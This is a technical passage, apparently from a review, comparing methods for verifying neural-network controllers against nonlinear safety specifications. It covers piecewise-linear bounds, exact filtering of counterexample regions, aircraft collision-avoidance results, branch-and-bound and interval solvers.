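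Suppose each hat is now replaced with its own linear upper bound. At t = 0, the bounds on the two outer hats contribute at least half of 220.5 each, or 220.5 together. A line above the hat at 70 must be at least 1 at the hat's peak and at least 0 at −210, so it is at least 3/4 at t = 0, and the same holds for the hat at −70. The inner hats therefore add at least 2 × 3/4 × 24.5 = 36.75, which brings the bound to at least 257.25. The true value at t = 0 is zero and the single chord gave 220.5, so the tighter approximation has produced a looser bound. This example doesn't explain why N = 2 did so badly, because with two pieces the middle hat has height zero and the bound stays at 220.5. The real specification also has several nonlinear terms, and their errors may combine differently.

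*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting a single linear bound to the whole piecewise-linear bound at once. The method chooses a slope and then raises the line just far enough to lie on or above the piecewise bound at every grid point. In the example, a horizontal line only has to reach the highest of the four heights, so it is again at 220.5. Tightening the piecewise bound can therefore never loosen a line of the same slope.

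The number of false regions may also rise simply because there are more cells, even though the band is thinner. The count is of regions on which the network is affine, and a region can count twice if a cell boundary cuts it in two.

A rough calculation for the four-layer network suggests that overhead and looseness both matter. Going from no bounds to N = 1 removed 3,769 false regions and saved 141 seconds. If the removed regions account for the entire saving, each one took about 0.037 seconds. At that rate, false regions took about 210 of the 300 seconds at N = 2 and about 49 of the 139 seconds at N = 3. This leaves about 90 seconds for everything else in both cases, compared with about 16 seconds at N = 1, so overhead would be much larger at the two higher settings. The estimate assumes that every region takes equally long, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

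### What the measurements leave open

Teuber and colleagues ran each configuration once, on one machine. They explain that they lacked the computing resources to repeat the experiments, and that their main results were categorical, because N³V solved problems that the other tools did not. This reasonably justifies single runs for those comparisons, but not for a difference such as 47 versus 53 seconds. The underlying verifier, nnenum, also runs on several processor threads, which can make running times vary. The gap between 87 and 300 seconds is probably too large to be noise, and the false-region counts differ by a similar factor.

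These networks have only two inputs, so extra cells increase the computation only mildly. The published query counts for the aircraft networks again cover only N = 1, and they already reach 21,800. Those queries cover a range of relative heights, vertical speeds and times to a near-collision. Doubling the number of pieces along all three inputs could require up to eight times as many queries, or about 174,000.

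An experiment to separate the causes would change the cells and the bounds independently:

- The first run would keep the single-piece bounds but cut the cells at the breakpoints for three pieces. Any slowdown compared with the ordinary N = 1 run would come from the additional cells.
- The second run would use the same cells with the three-piece bounds, so any difference from the first run would come from the bounds themselves.
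- The third run would split every maximum into separate cases instead of merging it into one linear bound, which would show how much tightness the merging loses.

Each run would need to record the number of queries, the time spent at each stage and the share of randomly sampled points that lie in the band, and to count each affine region only once. Repeating the runs on networks with two to five inputs, trained from different random starting points, would test the 2^d estimate. A version of the tool that approximates each case separately would supply the per-region baseline that the published runs lack. Teuber and colleagues have published N³V with their benchmarks and scripts, so other researchers could do this without rebuilding the tool.

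### Evidence from other encodings

Sidrane and colleagues found extra pieces less of a burden. They encode the bounds and the network together as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each extra piece adds yes/no variables. In their experiments, this did not immediately make the problem harder, and the network's own variables affected the difficulty much more. They therefore used enough pieces to keep the largest relative error below 2%. For the braking curve, this takes four chords if error is measured relative to the curve's largest value, 50. That is one more chord than the highest setting tested with N³V.

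The two results are compatible because a mixed-integer solver can leave a yes/no variable undecided until it matters, whereas Mosaic lists the cells before the verifier starts. Sidrane and colleagues give no running times for different numbers of pieces, so it isn't clear how far their observation extends.

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) argues that bounding activation functions with several segments would "drastically reduce the verification scalability", and describes one upper and one lower line as the most widely adopted choice. This argument is stronger for activation functions than for safety conditions, because a network may have thousands of units that each need bounds, while a safety specification usually has only a few nonlinear atoms.

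### Choosing the pieces automatically

The user of N³V picks a single value of N, which OVERT applies to every nonlinear term. Two recent methods choose the pieces automatically, but both were designed for activation functions.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) sets an error tolerance, which determines the number of pieces. Its algorithm starts at the left end of the range and keeps doubling the length of a chord until the error exceeds the tolerance. It then finds the point where the error equals the tolerance, ends the piece there and starts the next one. The pieces are therefore shorter where the function curves more strongly. For the braking curve with a tolerance of 1, each full piece spans about 28 units of speed, so four pieces cover speeds from 0 to 100.

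Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, instead fix the total number of pieces and divide them among the units of a network. Their method has three steps:

1. For each unit, dynamic programming finds the smallest possible error for every number of pieces. It tries each possible end point for the first piece and combines that piece's error with the best stored result for the rest of the range.
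2. An error analysis gives each unit a weight, which limits how much an error in that unit can change the network's output.
3. The method chooses the number of pieces for each unit so that the weighted sum of the errors is as small as possible within the budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items under a weight limit.

Dividing pieces unevenly between functions can reduce the total error. Suppose two equally weighted functions have errors of 8/n² and 1/n² with n pieces, and six pieces are available. Giving each function three pieces produces a total error of 8/9 + 1/9 = 1. Giving the first function four and the second two reduces it to 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

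Schwartz and colleagues tested the method on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which every unit has its own learned activation function. On benchmarks with 20 to 22,000 parameters, it gave consistently narrower output ranges than dividing the same number of pieces equally, in roughly the same total time. Computing the allocation can take a significant share of that time for small networks, but users can compute it once and reuse it for many queries. This would suit Mosaic, which also reuses the formulas for a physical system after the network is retrained.

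Mosaic would need a different budget, however. Schwartz and colleagues add up the pieces because the total determines the size of their mixed-integer program. In Mosaic, the piece counts along different inputs multiply, so four pieces along one input and two along another produce 8 boxes, while three along each produce 9. In this example, the uneven division gives both a smaller error and fewer boxes. The budget could limit the product of the piece counts, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms, which would again give a knapsack problem. The weights would also have to reflect how many false violations each atom causes, which depends on the network.

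## What happens when the approximation raises a false alarm?

Tighter linear bounds reduce the number of false alarms, but for some safe networks no finite number of pieces removes them all.

Consider a controller simpler than the cruise control. Its network takes only the closing speed v, between 0 and 100, and outputs the gap g(v) at which the car starts emergency braking. The car avoids a collision if g(v) ≥ v²/200, so a violation is a speed at which g(v) < v²/200. Suppose the network has a single ReLU unit and computes

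g(v) = 8 + 0.8·max(0, v − 40).

An exact check below confirms that this network is safe at every speed. But at a speed of 40, it brakes at a gap of 8, exactly the gap the car needs. OVERT raises its upper bounds slightly above the curve to guard against rounding errors, so its bound at this speed is above 8 no matter how many pieces it has. The linear verifier therefore reports a possible violation at v = 40.

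Verification with sound bounds alone misses no violation, but it is incomplete because it can fail to prove that a safe network is safe. Mosaic restores completeness by checking each alarm against the original polynomials.

### From a point to a region

Mosaic checks a whole region around each counterexample that the linear verifier returns, because even if that point is spurious, there may be a real violation right beside it. Excluding only the point and searching again doesn't help, because a continuous range contains infinitely many other points.

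The ReLU units that the counterexample z₀ activates determine the region. On all inputs with the same activation pattern, the network is a single affine function ω, and the value entering each unit is also an affine function of the network's inputs. The conditions for each unit to stay active or inactive are therefore linear inequalities, and together they describe a polytope ι that contains z₀. Teuber and colleagues call the pair (ι, ω) a counterexample region.

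The number of activation patterns is finite, so a search for all counterexample regions must end. N³V gets the regions from nnenum, which produces them as it divides the input set. Mosaic could also use any other complete linear verifier. It would get a counterexample from the verifier, compute its region, exclude that region from the query and repeat until the verifier returns "unsatisfiable".

### The exact filter

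Each cell has a linear query L and a stored polynomial condition P. For each counterexample region in the cell, Mosaic asks an exact arithmetic solver whether some input z and output x satisfy

z ∈ ι and x = ω(z) and L(z, x) and P(z, x).

By the filter lemma, the region contains a real violation of L and P if and only if this formula has a solution. Inside ι, ω(z) is the network's actual output, so any solution is a real input-output pair that satisfies both conditions. Conversely, any violation inside ι solves the formula. If the formula has no solution, Mosaic discards the region as a false alarm.

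The solver doesn't need variables for the outputs, because it can replace x with ω(z) everywhere. In the cruise control, for example, the acceleration within a region has the form a = αp + βv + γ with constants α, β and γ. The product v·a then becomes αpv + βv² + γv, whose only variables are the gap p and the closing speed v. The exact problem therefore has at most as many variables as the network has inputs, here two. A direct encoding of the four-layer cruise-control network would also need variables for its 256 ReLU units.

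Only the number of variables in the formula is strictly independent of the network's size, although Teuber and colleagues say this of the formula's size as a whole. Describing the polytope can take up to one inequality per ReLU unit, but many are usually redundant. The number of variables affects an exact solver's worst-case running time much more than the number of inequalities does.

### An example with one ReLU

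The braking controller has two regions, one on each side of v = 40. With a single chord as the upper bound on v²/200, the linear query for a violation is g(v) < v/2. It raises alarms in both regions:

| Region | Network's output | Speeds with an alarm | Condition for a real violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| v from 0 to 40 | 8 | above 16 | v² > 1,600 |
| v from 40 to 100 | 0.8v − 24 | below 80 | (v − 40)(v − 120) > 0 |

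The condition in the second row comes from multiplying 0.8v − 24 < v²/200 by 200 and moving all terms to one side. The first condition requires a speed above 40, which is outside the first region. The second requires a speed below 40 or above 120, which is outside the second region. The exact solver rejects both alarms, so the network is safe.

Now change the weight from 0.8 to 0.6. In the second region the network's output becomes 0.6v − 16, and a real violation requires

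(v − 40)(v − 80) > 0,

which is true for speeds above 80. The linear verifier might return v = 60 as its counterexample. At that speed the network brakes at a gap of 20 when 18 would be enough, so this point is a false alarm. But the same region contains real violations. At a speed of 100, the network brakes at a gap of 44 and the car needs 50. A check of the returned point alone would have dismissed the alarm.

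### When the method is complete

The completeness theorem states that Mosaic returns "unsafe" if and only if some input z, together with the network's output g(z), lies in the range R and satisfies the query. It has three conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear. A network with smooth activation functions, such as sigmoids, generally has no regions on which it is affine.
- The query contains only polynomial constraints. No algorithm can decide every formula that also contains sines.
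- Every input and output has a lower and an upper limit, because the linear bounds are valid only within a fixed range.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) shows what happens without the second condition. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. The method goes through a ReLU network's linear regions one at a time to check whether the network is a valid certificate. The check is sound and complete if the system's equations are polynomial. For equations with trigonometric or exponential functions, it uses dReal, which loosens every condition by a small δ. An alarm may therefore be false, but an "unsatisfiable" answer is still a proof.

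The proof of the theorem follows Mosaic's steps. Adding the implications doesn't change the solutions of the query, and the cells cover all of those solutions. The enumeration finds every region that contains a violation of the linear query, and the filter decides whether each of these regions contains a real violation. The procedure ends because there are finitely many cells and regions. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic.

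The same steps explain the worst-case cost. For a query with M atoms and a network with N ReLU units and I inputs, there are up to 2^M combinations of truth values and up to 2^N regions for each. Each exact check can take 2^(2^I) steps with cylindrical algebraic decomposition. Multiplying these gives

2^(M + N + 2^I).

The bound for a direct encoding is 2^(M + 2^(N+I)). With 5 atoms, 10 units and 2 inputs, Mosaic's bound is 2^19, or about 524,000, while the direct encoding's is 2^4101, a number with 1,235 digits.

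This advantage depends on the network having few inputs. The aircraft queries have up to 112 atoms and three varying inputs, and the networks have 270 units. Together, the atoms and units contribute up to 382 to the exponent of the bound, while the exact check contributes only 8. With nine inputs, the exact check would contribute 512 and become the largest term. The nine-input threshold is approximate because the bound leaves out constant factors.

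### The aircraft collision-avoidance study

Teuber and colleagues tested the full procedure on eight of the nine aircraft networks, each with six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units. They left out the network used after "clear of conflict", the message that no manoeuvre is necessary. They assumed that the other aircraft, the intruder, was in level flight. The inputs covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until a near-collision.

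| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | First counterexample after | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 2 min | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 5 min | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 h | 58 min | 5,360 |
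| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 h | 22 min | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 h | 83 min | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 h | 32 min | 7,846 |

In one of the violations, the pilot is following an advisory to climb when the network recommends a descent, and a near-collision occurs six seconds later.

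The two safe networks probably finished sooner because Mosaic produced far fewer queries for them. For the unsafe networks, most of the time went into listing every region after the first counterexample, so a user who only wants to know whether a network is safe could stop much earlier. The exact checks were fast here, since the longest run took 5.45 hours for 49,428 regions, or about 0.4 seconds per region including all other work.

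A complete list of unsafe regions also helps with retraining. When retraining the cruise-control network, Teuber and colleagues started about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except when the gap was below 0.08 and the closing speed was at most about 2. In those cases, a backup controller can apply the brakes.

The "do not climb" network is the strongest practical argument for the exact filter. The linear bounds alone produced false alarms for this network, and N³V could prove it safe only by checking those alarms exactly. But Teuber and colleagues don't report how many false alarms there were or whether tighter bounds would have removed them, so the result shows only that these particular bounds were too loose, not that every practical linear approximation would have failed.

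The two networks were also proved safe only in a limited sense. The proofs do not cover "clear of conflict" advisories, which the study left out, and a partial search with climbing and descending intruders found unsafe advisories from both networks.

### Comparison with hand-made approximations

Julian and colleagues had earlier checked networks of the same design using linear approximations derived by hand, with no exact check afterwards. Their queries took 11 hours on nine processor threads. Each query returned at most one counterexample, so the results show where some violations are but not how far they extend. About two-thirds of the counterexamples (2,605 of 3,957) involved "clear of conflict" advisories, which the later study left out.

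They also tested whether shorter line segments would change the result. For the network used after "clear of conflict", they tried segments from 0.125 to 2 seconds long and approximated the unsafe region from both the outside and the inside. Every version found 1,476 counterexamples. They suggest this is because most counterexamples lie near straight parts of the boundary. Any counterexample inside an inner approximation is also unsafe under the original curve, and the outer approximations found no more counterexamples than the inner ones, so the straight segments probably caused few or no false alarms.

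This is compatible with the "do not climb" result. A few false alarms make little difference when a network has many real violations, because the verdict is "unsafe" either way, but a single false alarm prevents the verifier from proving that a safe network is safe.

The two studies reached different results for the "do not climb" network under different assumptions. Julian and colleagues found 117 counterexamples, even without counting "clear of conflict" advisories. Teuber and colleagues proved the network safe, but only for intruders in level flight. Julian and colleagues divided the aircraft's climb rates into intervals of 2 feet per second and assumed the worst rate in each. They also assumed that the two aircraft might never separate horizontally again, because the network has no input for their horizontal closing speed. These two assumptions enlarge the unsafe region, and an exact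 solver would not remove the resulting alarms because it would be solving the same model.

Some of the counterexamples were real but almost impossible to avoid. In some situations, the region where climbing is unsafe meets the region where descending is unsafe at a single point. To satisfy the specification, the network would have to switch between the two advisories exactly there. Julian and colleagues propose changing the specification, which a filter cannot do, so that it requires safe advice only in states where at least two advisories are safe.

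A different method can also give a different verdict on similar networks. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) bounded the networks' outputs and computed every way an encounter could unfold. They proved networks safe when aircraft movements stay within certain limits, but relaxing those limits could lead to unsafe encounters.

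### When the exact check takes too long

The theorem guarantees that every exact check eventually ends, but a check may take too long to be useful. Teuber and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the airship completed a test of 30,000 steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The test missed them because its gusts were random and dangerous sequences of gusts are extremely rare.

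N³V stopped each exact check after 4 seconds, so a check could confirm a violation, rule one out or leave the region undecided. To remain sound, the tool has to keep undecided regions on its list of potentially unsafe ones. It completed this list in 4.1 hours and found 72 regions with concrete violations. The paper does not report how many regions remained undecided, but if the checks ran one after another, at most about 3,700 can have timed out in those 4.1 hours.

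The 72 confirmed regions are enough to show that the network is unsafe. But if the solver had confirmed none and left even one undecided, N³V could not have given a verdict. The method is therefore still sound with a time limit, but no longer complete. An engineer could treat the undecided regions as unsafe and switch to a backup controller there, but this might mean replacing the network in places where it works well.

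Another response is to avoid exact arithmetic. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) encloses the nonlinear terms between linear bounds, so it doesn't need a nonlinear solver. It reports better results than existing solver-based tools, and on much larger networks. Those experiments concern barrier certificates, so they don't show that N³V would be faster without its filter. A method that uses only linear bounds can fail on networks with no margin for error, such as the one-unit braking controller at a speed of 40.

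## When does approximating each region afresh work better?

Per-case approximation repeats work where relaxed cases overlap. Per-box approximation avoids this by cutting the input range into boxes before approximating. The sides of the boxes are already linear and need no relaxing, so neighbouring boxes share only their common side. The verifier therefore doesn't explore any interior point in more than one box, however loose the bounds inside each box are.

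Under the two-part rule for the cruise control, each side of the braking curve has its own kind of violation, so only one kind is possible in a box that the curve misses. The curve still runs through some boxes, where the relaxed versions of the two cases overlap as before. A per-box verifier can avoid analyzing the overlap twice by computing the network's possible outputs once for the box and comparing them with both kinds of violation.

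### What a small box gains

A chord's largest error shrinks with the square of the interval's width. This is also true of the pieces of a global approximation, but a per-box method can shorten intervals selectively.

A verifier can cut the square of speeds and gaps from 0 to 100 into four equal boxes, then keep cutting only the boxes that the braking curve passes through. When the smallest boxes are 1/32 as wide as the square, there are 121 boxes, compared with 1,024 in a uniform grid of the same fineness. In practice the verifier needs even fewer, because it can stop cutting a box as soon as the bounds prove it safe. If the network brakes hard throughout a box, even a very crude bound on the curve may be enough to prove that.

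A small box also limits the range of the network's outputs. The cruise-control specification contains the term v·a/1000, the product of the closing speed and the network's acceleration. McCormick envelopes are off by at most a quarter of the product of the widths of the two variables' ranges. With speeds from −200 to 200 and accelerations from −100 to 100, the error in this term can reach 20. If the verifier finds that the network's acceleration lies between −100 and −60 in a box with speeds from 0 to 50, the largest error there falls to 0.5. Mosaic computes its bounds before it examines the network, so it can't build them from the narrower acceleration range.

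The query for each box is also simpler. The limits of the box replace the breakpoints, so the method adds no true/false atoms to the formula and needs no SAT solver to list cells.

### What the boxes cost

With d inputs, suppose no second derivative of a function, including the mixed ones, exceeds M in size. The tangent plane at the centre of a box of width w is then off by at most

½ · d² · M · (w/2)² = d²Mw²/8,

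because there are d² second derivatives and each coordinate is at most w/2 from the centre. As with the cells of a global approximation, halving every side turns one box into 2^d. Cutting only along a curved boundary helps less as the dimension grows, because the boundary itself has d − 1 dimensions and the number of boxes along it still grows by a factor of about 2^(d−1). With five inputs, five halvings produce about 33.6 million boxes on a uniform grid and on the order of a million along a boundary. The verifier has to compute new bounds for every box it examines.

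The method also fails to verify some safe networks, however long it runs. The one-unit braking controller from the discussion of false alarms has no margin at a speed of 40. If a verifier keeps halving the range from 0 to 100, no cut falls on 40. The verifier therefore proves every other box safe but never decides the one containing 40, which is about 0.0001 wide after 20 halvings.

If the verifier cuts at 40, where the ReLU unit switches on, it finishes at once. The network is linear on each side and the chords touch the curve at 40, so the bounds give a margin of exactly zero, which is enough for the proof. If OVERT's safety gap were added to the chords, the proof would fail again.

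A margin of zero along a whole curve is worse, and even a perfect cruise controller has one at the edge of the invariant. The edge passes through 22 boxes of a 16-by-16 grid, 44 of a 32-by-32 grid and 92 of a 64-by-64 grid, and a verifier that relies on bounds alone would have to keep cutting all of them. A per-box method could instead hand the remaining boxes to an exact solver, as Mosaic does with its counterexample regions.

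### Cutting ranges inside the network

Cutting the inputs is hopeless for a network that classifies images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so halving each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, cut the ranges of values inside the network instead. Their method, GenBaB, is part of α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition. It works as follows:

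1. GenBaB expresses the property as a number that must be positive. Working back from this number to the inputs, it replaces each nonlinear function with a line below or above it, depending on the sign of the function's coefficient. This yields a linear lower bound in terms of the inputs, whose smallest value over the input range is easy to compute.
2. If that value is positive, the property holds. Otherwise GenBaB picks a neuron that feeds a nonlinear function and cuts its range from l to u at a point p.
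3. It draws new lines for the function on each of the two shorter ranges and computes the lower bound again. It discards a branch once the bound is positive and keeps cutting the others.

A ReLU unit has an obvious cutting point at zero, because it is linear on either side. Since a sine has no such point, GenBaB chooses the cutting point p that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance, once per network, and stores them in a table. This took less than two minutes for networks with simple activation functions and about 12 minutes for more complex designs.

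GenBaB chooses the neuron by estimating how much each possible cut would raise the final bound, using linear bounds saved from the first pass. It saves more time by leaving the ranges of the other neurons unchanged after a cut, so it approximates afresh only the functions that the cut directly affects.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on image classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons. The table shows how many of 100 images each version verified within five minutes. They had removed images that a simple bound could verify and those for which an attack found a counterexample.

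| Activation function | No cutting | Cutting at midpoints, older choice of neuron | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from the new way of choosing neurons, which raised the number of verified images for the sine network from 9 to 56. Optimising the cutting points added only four more. Larger networks remained difficult, and GenBaB verified 22 images for the sine network with 500 neurons per layer.

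These tests concern nonlinear activation functions and a linear property. The power-grid benchmark has nonlinear physical constraints, so it is closer to the problem of nonlinear specifications. It had 23 instances at the time, one of which had a counterexample. GenBaB proved the other 22, but only 16 without cutting. With cuts only at ReLU units and the same way of choosing neurons, it proved 21. Cutting the other nonlinear functions therefore added only one proof, and the ReLU units caused most of the difficulty on this benchmark.

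Cutting a neuron's range at a value p can bring back some of the overlap between cases. An input gives each neuron a single value, so the two branches should share only the inputs for which that value is exactly p. But the verifier uses only linear bounds on the neuron, so an input whose true value is slightly below p may be allowed in both branches. The branches therefore behave partly like relaxed cases. Each one is still quick to check, because computing a linear bound takes much less time than an exact search.

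### Cutting the state space to check a barrier certificate

Control systems usually have far fewer inputs than images, which makes cutting the input range practical. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* does this for networks that serve as safety certificates. Such a network B assigns a number to every state, and no state outside the safe region may have a number of zero or more. Wherever B is at least zero, some permitted control must also keep

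(rate of change of B) + B ≥ 0.

As B approaches zero, its permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so the system can always stay where B is not negative.

B's rate of change is its gradient multiplied by the system's velocity, and both are nonlinear functions of the state. The method divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and their counterparts in higher dimensions. On each simplex, it computes linear bounds on B, its gradient and the velocity, and combines them with McCormick envelopes. A linear function on a simplex takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so the final check only has to evaluate the corners.

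The check uses two sets of bounds. Passing with the pessimistic set proves the condition on the whole simplex, while failing with the optimistic set proves that the certificate is invalid. These bounds serve the same purpose as Mosaic's over- and under-approximations, but the method computes them afresh for every simplex. If neither test is conclusive, the method cuts the simplex across its longest edge and checks both halves. Most cuts occur where B or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero.

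The experiments covered six systems, four with two state variables, one with three and one with four. Four of them also have results for dReal, which checks the nonlinear condition directly:

| Layer sizes | Regions examined | Time | Time for dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
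| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | – |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | – |

Four of the networks are the same size, but the number of regions they needed varies by a factor of more than 2,000. The system and how narrowly the certificate satisfies the condition evidently affect this number much more than network size does. Network size mainly affects the time per region, which was about 16 milliseconds for the largest network and between 0.7 and 1.6 milliseconds for the others. Recomputing bounds is therefore fast, at least on a graphics processor that handles many regions at once.

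On the two systems that dReal finished, the new method was over 300 times as fast. This is strong evidence that linear bounds on small regions beat applying a nonlinear solver to a whole network. It is little help in comparing the method with global approximation, which also avoids nonlinear solving of the whole network. Nobody has yet shown how the method performs with more than four variables, where the number of regions may become the main problem.

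### Interval solvers

Interval solvers use an even simpler approximation, in which each variable has only a lower and an upper limit. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents one such solver, JET. It rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding errors can't remove a solution. It accepts nonlinear functions directly and needs no yes/no variables for ReLU units.

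JET passes bounds through the constraints in both directions. Suppose the gap p is between 0 and 8, the speed v is between 0 and 100, and the query requires p ≥ v²/200. Since p is at most 8, v² can be at most 1,600, so the solver lowers the upper limit on the speed from 100 to 40 without splitting anything. When no constraint narrows a range further, JET halves the widest input range and tests the midpoint of the resulting box as a possible counterexample. It stops splitting a box once it is no wider than 10⁻⁶. If such boxes remain at the end, the answer is "unknown", as it would be for the braking controller at a speed of 40.

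Intervals lose precision because they ignore how variables depend on each other. On a box with speeds from 79.5 to 80.5, the braking distance v²/200 varies by 0.8, and an interval solver keeps only that range. A chord follows the slope of the curve and is off by at most 0.00125. The interval's width shrinks in proportion to the box's width, while the chord's error shrinks with the square of the box's width, so intervals generally need many more boxes for the same precision.

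Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine instances of a benchmark with linear conditions. It correctly found counterexamples for two small instances within five minutes and timed out on the other seven. The CPU version of α,β-CROWN wrongly declared the same two networks safe when its usual search for counterexamples was switched off. This preliminary test supports using interval arithmetic to guard against rounding errors, but JET isn't yet a practical alternative to the faster verifiers.

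### Bounds that follow a moving set

A controller's safety often depends on which states the system can reach over many time steps. The set of states it can reach at any one step may be small, even if the system travels a long way in total. If the closing speed at some step must lie between 40 and 45, one chord over that interval is within about 0.03 of the braking curve. A global approximation from 0 to 100 would need 20 equal pieces to be as tight.

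Sidrane and colleagues note that OVERT's approximation of the equations of motion varies with the set of states it has to cover. When the set is known to be small, a tool can therefore use OVERT to compute tighter bounds, whereas Mosaic uses OVERT for one fixed range.

Following a set step by step introduces its own error, called the wrapping effect, because the tool has to enclose the set in a simple shape before moving on. If a system rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, the smallest upright square around the rotated one has sides √2 times as long. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the enclosure's sides are 16 times as long. Cutting the initial set into smaller cells reduces the error, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. Sidrane and colleagues reduce it by keeping the equations that link several steps and solving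 them together.

Researchers who study nonlinear systems without neural networks have long had a similar choice. *Constructing verification models of nonlinear Simulink systems* explains that the reason to approximate is that very scalable tools exist for piecewise affine models but not for nonlinear ones. The usual method is hybridization, which divides the state space into domains and replaces the nonlinear dynamics in each with simpler ones plus a bounded disturbance. For speeds from 40 to 60, for instance, v²/200 becomes 0.5v − 12 plus an unknown number between −0.5 and 0.

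Static hybridization fixes the domains before the analysis starts, while dynamic (on-the-fly) hybridization creates a new domain around the current set of states as it moves. *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems Using Hybridization and Dynamics Scaling* (Li, Bak and Bogomolov, 2020) describes hybridization as building piecewise linear dynamics around the reachable states, so the model includes no detail about states the system never visits.

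In *Scalable static hybridization methods for analysis of nonlinear systems*, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2016) present static methods that they describe as scalable, disputing the view of several research groups that only dynamic hybridization was effective. Like global approximation, static hybridization does all the approximating in advance, but it uses separate domains, as per-box approximation does. Bounds can therefore be computed in advance even when the space is divided. The main drawback is having to choose the domains before knowing where the system will go.

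### One verifier call or several?

The closest direct comparison concerns image classifiers. When an image rotates, each pixel's brightness is a nonlinear function of the angle. Earlier work bounded this function with one line below and one above. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses several lines on each side and requires the brightness to satisfy all of these bounds at once.

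To find the lines, the method divides the range of angles into parts and fits one line to each part using sampled angles. Each line must be valid at every sample in the whole range but only has to be tight in its own part. The method then uses a separate search to bound how far the lines could be wrong between samples, and shifts them by that amount.

The alternative is to verify each part of the range separately. Batten and colleagues argue that this can be "hugely time consuming" because every part needs its own verifier call, while their method solves some small linear programs and then calls the verifier once. They limit the claim to tight verifiers, such as the mixed-integer one they use, because a loose verifier would lose much of the extra precision.

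Their results show the percentage of images verified with single lines and with two lines per side:

| Test | Verifier calls per image | Single lines | Two lines per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation by 10° | 1 | 20% | 48% |
| Digits, shearing | 1 | 18% | 50% |
| Digits, scaling | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Digits, translation | 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Digits, rotation by 30° | 10 | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Colour images, rotation and shearing | 4 | 65.0% | 66.0% |

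In the first four rows, all from the same convolutional network, the extra lines helped a lot and shortened the average running time. They helped less on a small two-layer network, where the share of scaled images verified stayed at 24% while the time rose from 1.1 to 51 seconds. In the last two rows, where the range was already split into parts, the gain was only one or two percentage points. The function is almost straight over a short range of angles, so a second line adds little.

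The main experiments don't directly test the argument against splitting. A direct test would compare one call with extra lines to several calls with single lines, on the same network and transformation. The split tests used a different, larger network for the digits, so their high percentages may be due as much to the network as to the splitting. Still, several easy calls can evidently take less time than one hard call. With single lines, the ten-part rotation reportedly took 38 seconds, compared with 1,447 seconds for the unsplit 10-degree rotation.

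Splitting the range can also tighten a bound when adding lines in a single call cannot. If a function has to lie below several lines at once, the bound they form is straight or bends downward. The braking curve bends upward, so its best upper bound of this kind from 0 to 100 is a single chord. Splitting the range at 50 and using one chord on each half reduces the largest error to a quarter.

Mosaic's bounds don't have this limitation, because they can join pieces with "or" as well as "and". But each "or" divides the input range, so Mosaic reaches the same precision by splitting too. Batten and colleagues' comparison therefore supports adding constraints that a verifier can process without splitting, which is only part of what Mosaic does.

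## Can global bounds be refined only where they matter?

A global approximation uses the same bounds in every case, but it has as many pieces in unimportant parts of the range as in critical ones. A per-box method concentrates on the critical parts, but its bounds apply only inside one box. Some solvers combine the two by starting with very crude bounds and adding a new linear constraint only when they find a false solution that it excludes. Each added constraint holds everywhere, so they can reuse it in every later case.

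### Incremental linearization

Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, describe such a method, built on the solver MathSAT:

1. The solver replaces every product with an uninterpreted function. It knows almost nothing about this function except that equal inputs give equal results, plus a few simple rules of multiplication.
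2. A linear solver looks for values that satisfy the formula. If there are none, the original formula has no solution either.
3. Otherwise, the method computes the true products for the values found. If these satisfy the formula too, the solution is real.
4. If not, the method adds a lemma, a linear fact that is true of multiplication but false for these values, and returns to step 2.

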